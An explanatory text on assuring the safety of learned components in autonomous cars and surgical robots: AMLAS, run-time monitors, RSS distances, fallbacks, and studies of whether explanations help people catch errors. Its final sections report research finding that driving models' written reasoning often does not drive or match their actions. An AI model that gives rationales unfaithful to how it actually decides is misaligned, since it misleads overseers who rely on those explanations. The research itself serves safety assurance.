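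In the first stage, engineers decide what the car needs from the detector, whatever technology the detector uses. They consider how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles and how much room the car needs to stop. In the example, the detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that a conventional backup can reduce the safety requirements on the learned component.

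The second stage turns these requirements into measures that suit a neural network. The detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors into one number. It must also keep that score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Each of these six features can take three or four values, which gives up to 1,728 combinations.

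Average accuracy can hide dangerous failures. A detector that found 19 of 20 signs in every frame they appeared in, but never found the twentieth, would be right in about 95% of frames, yet the car would still drive past the twentieth sign. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 18 imaginary signs a minute, so the car must detect a sign in several frames before it brakes. This removes random errors, but an advertisement that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

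The third stage concerns data, which Paterson and colleagues treat as a way of encoding the specification. They ask for four properties:

- Relevance: the images should resemble what the car will meet. The example uses pictures from Germany for a car in Britain, so the team has to remove the German signs.
- Accuracy: the labels should be right. Staff learn to draw each box around the whole sign, even when something hides part of it.
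- Balance: each class of sign should have enough examples.
- Completeness: the images should cover the conditions listed in the second stage. The example has too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones.

In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate networks, test them and record the reason for each choice. In the fifth, they test the chosen network on data they have not used before. This set deliberately includes a disproportionate number of hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. The developers may also be able to prove that fog below a certain density will not change the network's output on any image in the set, which is a form of the local robustness proof.

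The sixth stage covers the network's deployment in the car. The car's computer may store the network's weights less precisely than the one used for training, so the team repeats its tests on the car's hardware. After release, the car checks the detector's performance as it drives, and the developers watch for changes that make the original requirements unsuitable. In an AMLAS case for a program that helps to diagnose prostate cancer, the developers discovered after the program was in use that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. They had not foreseen this hazard and had to return to the first stage.

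The same kinds of evidence could support Goal 2b for the gallbladder robot:

| Evidence | For the gallbladder robot | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | Recordings from every type of camera in use, with labels from experienced surgeons | Anatomy that nobody thought to list |
| Performance by subgroup | Separate error rates for inflamed, scarred and unusual anatomy | Errors in groups with few recordings |
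| Robustness tests | Checks that added smoke, blood or glare does not change the labels | Changes outside the tested range |
| Monitoring in use | Reports of every label that a surgeon corrects | Errors that the surgeon does not notice |

Results by subgroup matter because a large test set may contain few cases from a particular group. Suppose the 3,000 error-free recordings include 60 in which the duct and artery cross. The upper limit on the error rate would then be 0.1% for patients overall but about 5% for those whose duct and artery cross.

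AMLAS evidence, unlike code inspection, covers only conditions that somebody thought to include. Its main benefit is that these conditions are written down, so a surgeon who reads the list can point out that it omits crossed tubes.

### From one component to the whole machine

York's researchers also have a method for complete machines, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes its eight phases. Engineers define where the machine will operate, identify dangerous scenarios there, and set out how the machine will stay safe in normal conditions, in difficult ones and after a failure. They then write safety requirements and show that the design meets them. The sixth phase traces individual failures, such as a network missing an object, to the harm they could cause. The seventh covers what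 happens when the machine leaves its operating domain and handing control to a person would be infeasible or unethical. The last phase is testing, including simulation.

Two further analyses separate errors in the machine's picture of the world from bad decisions based on a correct picture. Better vision would prevent the gallbladder robot from mislabelling the main bile duct as the cystic duct, but the robot could still label both correctly and decide to cut too close to where they join.

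Engineers have more experience with AMLAS than with SACE. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how a team that included none of AMLAS's developers applied it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of safety evidence. Others have applied it to a satellite that detects wildfires and to AI Clinician, a program that advises on sepsis treatment. The hardest part of the sepsis project was deciding what counted as unsafe treatment, which doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together.

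### Claims about interpretability

A developer may also want to claim that people can understand the machine well enough for its purpose. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, propose a reusable argument for this claim. The developer must show that the explanation method is right and faithful to the model, and that the right people receive the explanation at the right time and place, in a format they can follow.

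Their example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and referral. Eye doctors work in much the same order, so they can compare the map with the scan before they accept the diagnosis. The claim concerns the system's overall logic, because neither network is itself interpretable. The gallbladder robot could likewise show its labelled tubes on the surgeon's screen.

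Ward and Habli warn that explanations can mislead even when they closely match a model's outputs. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods can contribute to a safety case but cannot establish safety on their own.

### Safety cases for newer AI

Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that recent AI systems strain the traditional safety case in three ways. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot list every hazard from the design. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so developers often argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. An outside supplier may also make updates to the model that the owner does not control. The paper proposes reusable templates for these situations and safety cases that developers update as new test results arrive.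 Its case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so the templates have not yet been shown to work for a machine that could injure someone.

Robots and cars increasingly use large pretrained models too. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend using these models to help describe a scene or suggest a plan, but not to control the machine directly. The models would pass their results to the rest of the system through an interface with explicit conditions. A component that reports a pedestrian, for instance, would also give its uncertainty and the conditions in which its reports are reliable, and would report "unknown" when those conditions did not hold. Engineers could then test and monitor the interface, although the model would remain opaque.

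### Confirmation bias and unmeasured confidence

Leveson, among others, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had treated the work as paperwork.

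This bias has more scope in machine learning, because developers choose the data, the list of conditions and the measure of success. AMLAS therefore requires the final test data to be kept from them. But it also requires them to improve a network that fails. If they do this many times using the same final test, the network may perform well on that test but on little else.

Another criticism is that nobody knows how much confidence a finished case deserves. If a claim depends on five smaller claims and an assessor is 95% confident in each, confidence in the main claim could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how far the doubts overlap. Each 95% is also a judgement. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a case needs.

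Defenders can reply that the judgements exist whether or not anyone writes them down. In the gallbladder example, the robot depends on the assumption that the surgeon has exposed both tubes, with or without a written safety case. A reviewer can challenge that assumption if it is written down, but might otherwise never learn of it. Independent criticism can also counter the bias. A second team can try to argue that the machine is dangerous, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a government body or accredited outsider check each case before approval.

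The reply is a persuasive reason to prefer a written argument to an unwritten one, but it does not show that safety cases prevent accidents. The published uses of AMLAS show that engineers can follow the method and that it reveals hazards. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it through case studies that will produce qualitative results.

### A simple checker for a complex controller

The scissors rule in the gallbladder case is a small run-time monitor. It is separate from the learned controller, much simpler, and able to block a cut that the controller commands. If such a monitor blocks every dangerous action, the safety case needs strong evidence for the monitor but much weaker evidence for the controller, as with the whiskers on Anderson and Dennis's robot boat.

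The best-known general design is the Simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, the machine normally runs under a high-performance controller that engineers may be unable to verify fully. If a monitor detects that the machine is about to breach a safety limit, a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the switch can return control to the main controller once the machine is safe and stable.

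The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres a second towards a wall, takes 0.1 seconds to react and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.2 metres before it brakes and 1 metre while braking, so the monitor must switch to the backup at least 1.2 metres from the wall. If it waits until the robot is 1 metre away, the robot will hit the wall even if the backup works perfectly.

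The guarantee also depends on the monitor and backup running properly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If they share an operating system with the main controller, an operating system crash disables all three. Designers of refuelling machines avoid this by wiring interlocks separately.

Some backup controllers are themselves too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation. In designs of this type, the machine can always return to the last plan that passed the safety check. One case study uses neural networks to keep groups of F-16 aircraft apart. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The proof still requires a model of how the aircraft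 move and a precise definition of a collision, both of which are easier to supply for aircraft than for soft tissue.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies a similar idea to cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They noted that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, since other cars may hit it from any side, so they aimed for a car that never causes one. They wrote five rules of careful driving in mathematical form, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

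For this rule, the car needs enough room to stop if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The formula assumes the worst about the rear car too, which may be accelerating when this happens and may then brake only moderately:

minimum distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car's maximum acceleration is a, and its minimum guaranteed braking is b. B is the assumed maximum braking of the front car.

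*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculates distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres a second (about 56 miles an hour), using a reaction time of half a second and an acceleration of 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the rear car can count on braking at 0.6 g and the front car can brake at 1 g.

1. In the half second before it reacts, the rear car travels 12.9 metres and speeds up to 26.5 metres a second.
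2. It then needs another 59.5 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 31.9 metres.
4. The minimum distance is 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9, or 40.5 metres.

When the gap is larger than this, the car's main controller may drive freely within the limits on acceleration and braking. When the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking within the reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule will not hit the one in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than the formula assumes. An engineer can check the arithmetic by hand, regardless of which network controls the car.

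The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, while the front car has good grip, the minimum distance rises from 40.5 to 695.3 metres. If a boulder stops the front car instantly on a dry road, the rear car needs 72.4 metres. A car that always allowed for such events would be safe but almost useless in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to help set the assumed values.

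Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small sets of conditions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has recognised the conditions correctly. They also found that the original formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second comes up behind one travelling at 20. The rear car reacts at once and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 3. The rear car would stop in 56 metres and the front car in 67, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car gains 10 metres on the front car in the first two seconds, so they will collide unless they started at least 10 metres apart.

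The original proof was correct under its assumption that the front car would brake harder than the rear one. Because the rule was short and explicit, Koopman and colleagues were able to find the gap by analysing the formula and modelling the cars, and they published a correction.

### Regions the instrument cannot enter

Surgical robots have a version of the run-time monitor called a forbidden region or virtual fixture. The software stores a three-dimensional boundary around something the instrument must not touch. In each control cycle, it compares the position of the instrument's tip with the boundary and removes any movement that would take the tip across it. If the tip is at the boundary and a controller commands 10 millimetres a second towards a protected artery and 5 millimetres a second alongside it, the robot carries out only the second part, so the instrument slides along the boundary.

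The method suits bone well because bone keeps its shape. Stryker's Mako robot, for example, holds a saw that the surgeon guides by hand, and the arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut. The boundary comes from a scan, and trackers on the bone show where the bone is. If a learned controller ran such a robot, the boundary would limit its mistakes in the same way.

A gallbladder moves as the patient breathes and changes shape when an instrument pulls it. The robot also has to work very close to the main bile duct, which it must protect, because the cystic duct joins it. Suppose the instrument tip moves at 20 millimetres a second, takes 0.05 seconds to react and slows at 200 millimetres per second squared, so that it needs 2 millimetres to stop. If the software can locate the main duct only to within 3 millimetres, the boundary must be 5 millimetres from where the duct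 appears to be. If the safe place to cut were only 4 millimetres from the main duct, the robot could not make the cut. The designers would have to slow the instrument, improve the measurement or leave that cut to the surgeon.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

In soft tissue, a learned vision component would probably have to draw the boundary as well as guide the instruments. If it mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, it will draw the boundary around the wrong tube and the monitor will let the robot cut the duct it was supposed to protect, a weakness the scissors rule shares.

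RSS needs correct measurements too. If a car's sensors place the vehicle in front 45 metres away when it is really 35, the monitor will accept a gap that is too small. If they miss the vehicle, the monitor has no gap to check. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors inevitably carry over into a monitor's model of the world, and say that engineers should not treat that model as unquestionable truth.

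One remedy is a separate source of information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent systems for detecting any object. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 workshop in Manchester that brought together six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power and aviation. It lists a requirement that tests show the AI and the safety system are independent. For cars, radar or lidar can provide much of this independence. It is harder to achieve in surgery, because smoke and inflamed tissue may well mislead a second camera's software in the same way as the first's.

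Another remedy is a detector that identifies inputs unlike the training data and hands control to a person. Such detectors also make mistakes. Suppose 20 in 1,000 patients have anatomy that the robot cannot handle, and the detector catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm for 5% of ordinary patients. It would correctly stop 18 operations, stop another 49 unnecessarily and let two dangerous ones continue. Those two would exceed the one error in 1,000 that Goal 2b allows. Developers could make the detector more sensitive, but the surgeon would then face more false alarms and might start to ignore them.

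A detector for unusual images may miss some dangerous inputs because they can look ordinary. For example, a picture of crossed tubes contains the same colours, textures and instruments as any other picture of gallbladder surgery. Paterson and colleagues' list of open questions includes how to design monitoring that keeps a safety case valid throughout a system's life.

### When stopping is not safe

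A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. For a car, this usually means braking or pulling over, and Koopman and colleagues expect most cars to stop when they leave their operating domain. Stopping is often right, but on a motorway it may cause a crash behind the car. Pulling over can also do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car from the company Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The fallback relied on perception that was wrong, a weakness it shares with monitors that use the same sensors as the controller.

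Surgery has no equivalent of the roadside. What happens when a gallbladder robot stops depends on how far it has got:

| Stage | If the robot freezes | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first clip | Little immediate danger | Withdraw the instruments |
| While a gripper holds tissue | The tissue may tear as the patient breathes | Relax the grip, then withdraw |
| All clips on, nothing cut | The patient is stable for a while | Let the surgeon finish |
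| After a cut through an artery without a secure clip | The patient bleeds | Compress or clip the artery at once |

The last row undermines the usual reasoning behind Simplex, which relies on a backup simple enough to verify. To stop the bleeding, the backup would have to find the artery in a pool of blood and clip it without injuring anything nearby, which is harder than the task the main controller has just failed at. In practice the backup is the surgeon, so Goal 4 depends on whether the surgeon can take over in time.

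Designers can reduce this dependence by planning the operation around safe stopping points. The robot could place one clip, release the tissue and wait for a check before starting the next. The monitor could then block the cut until all the clips are secure, the surgeon has confirmed that it is the correct tube, and a second instrument is ready to control bleeding. The most dangerous stretch would last a second or two, and the robot would enter it only with a fallback ready. The safety case would need evidence for each stopping point. The British regulators' workshop likewise concluded that a safety case must cover fallback modes as well as normal operation.

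This is more difficult for the robots in ARPA-H's stroke programme, because they are intended for hospitals that have no specialist to take over. If a robot tears a blood vessel in the brain, withdrawing it will not stop the bleeding. A specialist might take control remotely, but the safety case would then need another goal to cover a failed connection.

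## Whether explanations make these systems safer

When neither a monitor nor a backup controller can make a robot safe, the last protection is usually a person, who can act more sensibly if they know what the machine is doing and why. Engineers can provide this information in two main ways. They can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow how it actually reaches a decision. Or they can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has made its decision. A saliency map, one common kind, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Researchers disagree about which of these a safety-critical machine needs, and some think it needs neither.

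### Readable models or proven results

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that all high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model in every case would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

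An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a car brakes at crossings because its network detects the painted stripes, while the explanation attributes the braking to pedestrians. Pedestrians and stripes nearly always appear together on the test roads, so the explanation looks accurate, but the car does not brake for pedestrians at a crossing with worn paint. Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, the map supporting "Siberian husky" for a photograph of a dog looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

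Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, although many engineers accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin.

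Endoscope video lacks the meaningful categories that the grid data had. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can still build some interpretability into vision models. No short list of rules will find a cystic duct in raw video. Her advice better fits later stages of the machine's processing, such as the rule for when the scissors may close.

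An incomplete explanation can also be accurate. An engineer who wants to know whether a pedestrian made a car brake can erase the pedestrian from the recording and run the same network again. This tests the network directly, without relying on a second model. The test answers only that one question, and only if the edited video is realistic.

The philosopher Alex John London took nearly the opposite position in 2019. He pointed out that medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still uncertain. Persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, because a theory of the disease implied that this would stop it returning. Trials later showed that the theory was false.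 London proposed that regulators approve an opaque system for the specific tasks it has performed accurately in trials.

Some writers call the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice" because it may lead to less accurate systems. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. This preference is a weak reason if patients are the ones harmed by the lower accuracy.

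London's comparison with drugs has a more serious problem. A drug stays the same after approval, while a driving network may change every month. A trial with a few thousand patients can show whether aspirin relieves pain, but a car's death rate is much harder to establish, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows. London's argument is persuasive for failures common enough to count. For rarer failures, engineers need other grounds for confidence, such as an understanding of how the machine works.

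One medical case supports both sides. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which doctors could see the weight given to asthma and correct it. London answers that the network's prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been using it to decide who needed intensive care, which is a different task. He is right about the task, but people could debate this only because someone had noticed the odd result for asthma.

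### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics ask more of machines than of human experts. People can give reasons for their decisions, but they are often mistaken about their own motives and make up a rationale afterwards. A surgeon who explains why she cut where she did is not describing the processes in her brain. Experiments reported by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society suggest that the difference in transparency between people and machines seems larger than it is because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

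Zerilli and colleagues think that people affected by an automated decision should have some right to an explanation. They want it to refer to beliefs and goals, as the explanations people give each other do. "The car slowed because it detected a child near the road" would be enough. An account of the network's weights would usually be longer and less useful.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision maker, and the second is that, if so, nobody should worry that it ought to be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, and for safety-critical machines the second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. A surgeon's unconscious bad habit harms that surgeon's patients, but a flaw in a driving network may be repeated in thousands of cars.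 People also know from experience roughly what mistakes to expect from each other. Few would expect a driver to see a pedestrian in one instant and a road sign in the next, as the network described by Burton and colleagues did. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some situations call for higher standards of transparency from algorithms than from people.

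All three positions include a prediction about what people will do with an explanation. Researchers have tested these predictions, mostly in medicine and on tasks much slower than surgery or driving.

### Experiments on noticing errors

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), included four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that had either two inputs or eight. Some saw the formula, including the amount it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the formula.

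People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. The final test used an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and gave a price that was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

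The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the visible formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The participants were not experts and nobody's safety was at stake. Still, for the surgeon watching a gallbladder robot, the result favours a warning that the anatomy looks unusual over a detailed view of how the robot labels tubes.

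Clinicians did not do much better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw three cases with advice from an ordinary AI model and three with advice from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

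| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0% without AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps made the bias quite easy to see, because they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

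With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the study rules out, with reasonable confidence, that the heatmaps reversed the whole 11-point loss. A regulator relying on explanations to make a biased model safe would need them to reverse all of it.

The closest evidence to surgery comes from an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that they were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so most of the possible improvement may have come before they saw a map. The review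 rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

An explanation's reliability can also differ between hospitals. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* tested a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. The study grouped surgeons by the size of the prostate glands they operated on. At one hospital, the system's explanations of its needle-handling ratings were more reliable for one group than another. At a second hospital there was no difference, and at a third the difference was reversed. A hospital therefore could not safely assume that explanations found reliable elsewhere would be as reliable for its own surgeons.

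### A more favourable result from 2026

Written explanations may work better than highlighted images. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone. Each of the others received one form of advice from GPT-4, a now outdated language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given little or no explanation.

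Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the short output, which gave almost no explanation. With the ranked list, they followed the wrong first choice 80% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning was therefore much safer than the ranked list, but no better than the short output.

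Part of the benefit may have come from more accurate advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave the short output. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference. However, it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They note that this restriction also removed cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

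Studies that include only correct advice cannot establish whether explanations make these systems safer. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice its participants received was correct. An explanation that merely makes people more willing to agree will improve results in such a study, but will do harm when the system is wrong.

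Nobody appears to have published a trial of explanations from an autonomous robot during real operations, or one showing that explanations help drivers prevent crashes. Explanations would probably be a weaker safeguard in those settings than the medical experiments suggest, because a radiologist can spend minutes on a case, whereas a surgeon watching SRT-H would have about three seconds before the next instruction.

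### Whether a driving model's words produce its path

Some driving models produce a written rationale along with the path they choose. The rationale is useful as an explanation only if it reflects how the model chose the path, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, reports that in some of them the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

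Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by changing their reasoning and checking whether the path changed. In one type of edit, "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became "nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", while the cameras still showed the original scene. Because any change of wording might disturb a model slightly, the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then compared the remaining effect with the effect of blanking the cameras.

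For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path on average only about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path about 16% as much as blanking the cameras. These two models seem to depend more on having some text in that position than on the text being true. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning. Reversing its stated decision moved its path an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

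A weak response to false text is not necessarily a fault. If the cameras show a truck on the right, a car that steers into it because a sentence in its reasoning has changed would be acting consistently with that reasoning, but dangerously. Designers may well want camera data to outweigh the text, but then they cannot present the text as the reason for the manoeuvre.

Manalu and colleagues also left the text alone and checked whether the path ended on the side that the model had named.

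| Model and test set | Scenes in which the text named left or right | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction matched the car's path no more often than chance. The measure may somewhat understate their agreement, since a car that nudges right around a truck on a left-hand bend can still end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's text nearly always matched its path, yet changing the text's meaning hardly moved the path. The most likely explanation is that the text and the path both follow from the same view of the road. The text could therefore help a passenger predict a turn, but an investigator could not assume that the stated reason had caused it.

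In a third test, the researchers erased the object that a model's text had given as the reason, such as a parked vehicle, and ran the model again. The new text never mentioned the missing object, so the models' text did reflect what the cameras showed. But the new path did not always match the new text.

Developers often improve a driving model by rewarding it for paths close to those of a good driver. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare the reasoning of two versions of the Alpamayo model, from before and after such training, on 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. Reasoning can also improve performance without being faithful, so better driving does not imply that a model's explanations are more truthful.

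They then trained a model with an additional reward for consistency. A second network, Pinocchio, checked whether the description matched the scene, the justification followed from the description, and the manoeuvre followed from the justification. The added reward raised their measure of faithfulness by 18% compared with training on path error alone, and by 4% compared with the best existing method of matching text to action. In artificial rare scenes, such as a fallen tree across the lane, the model responded to the change 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model.

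Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must pass checks of this kind, but that an unfaithful model can also pass them, because it may write a consistent story while computing its path in another way. Training for consistency could therefore make an unfaithful explanation harder to detect. The result on rare scenes is some evidence against this, since better-sounding text alone would not have made the model respond to a fallen tree. Developers would still need to edit the text, as Manalu and colleagues did, to test whether the explanations are faithful.

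### A robot built to answer questions

Designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the readable part of a machine make the decisions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose such a design and illustrate it with a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. The rover measures radiation at a series of waypoints, keeps a set distance from the steel drums and avoids highly radioactive areas if it can.

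The rover's decisions come from a program called a belief-desire-intention agent. The beliefs are logical statements about the surroundings, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B". The desires are long-term goals, and the intentions are the goals the agent is currently pursuing. The agent compares its beliefs with plans that engineers wrote in advance, then picks a plan. Neural networks do narrower jobs such as recognising objects. All the rover's information passes through a central component, which records what triggered each plan.

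Suppose the rover sets off for waypoint B but goes to C instead. The operator can ask why, and the program looks up the belief and the rule that caused the change: the sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B, and the rover must not hit obstacles. This is close to the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues want. It comes from the record of the decision, unlike a person's recollection or a sentence generated by a driving model.

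An inspector can also ask why the rover cannot go to waypoint X. The program then tests the instruction without moving the rover and reports which rule blocks it, for instance because X is too close to a drum. Each answer covers only one instruction, so these queries work best alongside a model checker like the one Anderson and Dennis discussed for the robot boat.

The learned parts remain opaque. If a network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover's explanation will accurately reflect the information it acted on, but that information will be wrong. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle. This is sensible because a person can check a picture without knowing how the network works. Their design was a proposal, so they offer no evidence that it would help operators catch more errors.

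Luckcuck and colleagues hope that explanations will increase trust, and they cite research in which explanations compensated for mildly undesirable behaviour by a robot. That could be a disadvantage in a nuclear waste store, because an operator who is more forgiving of a rover that explains its behaviour well may also be slower to report a fault.

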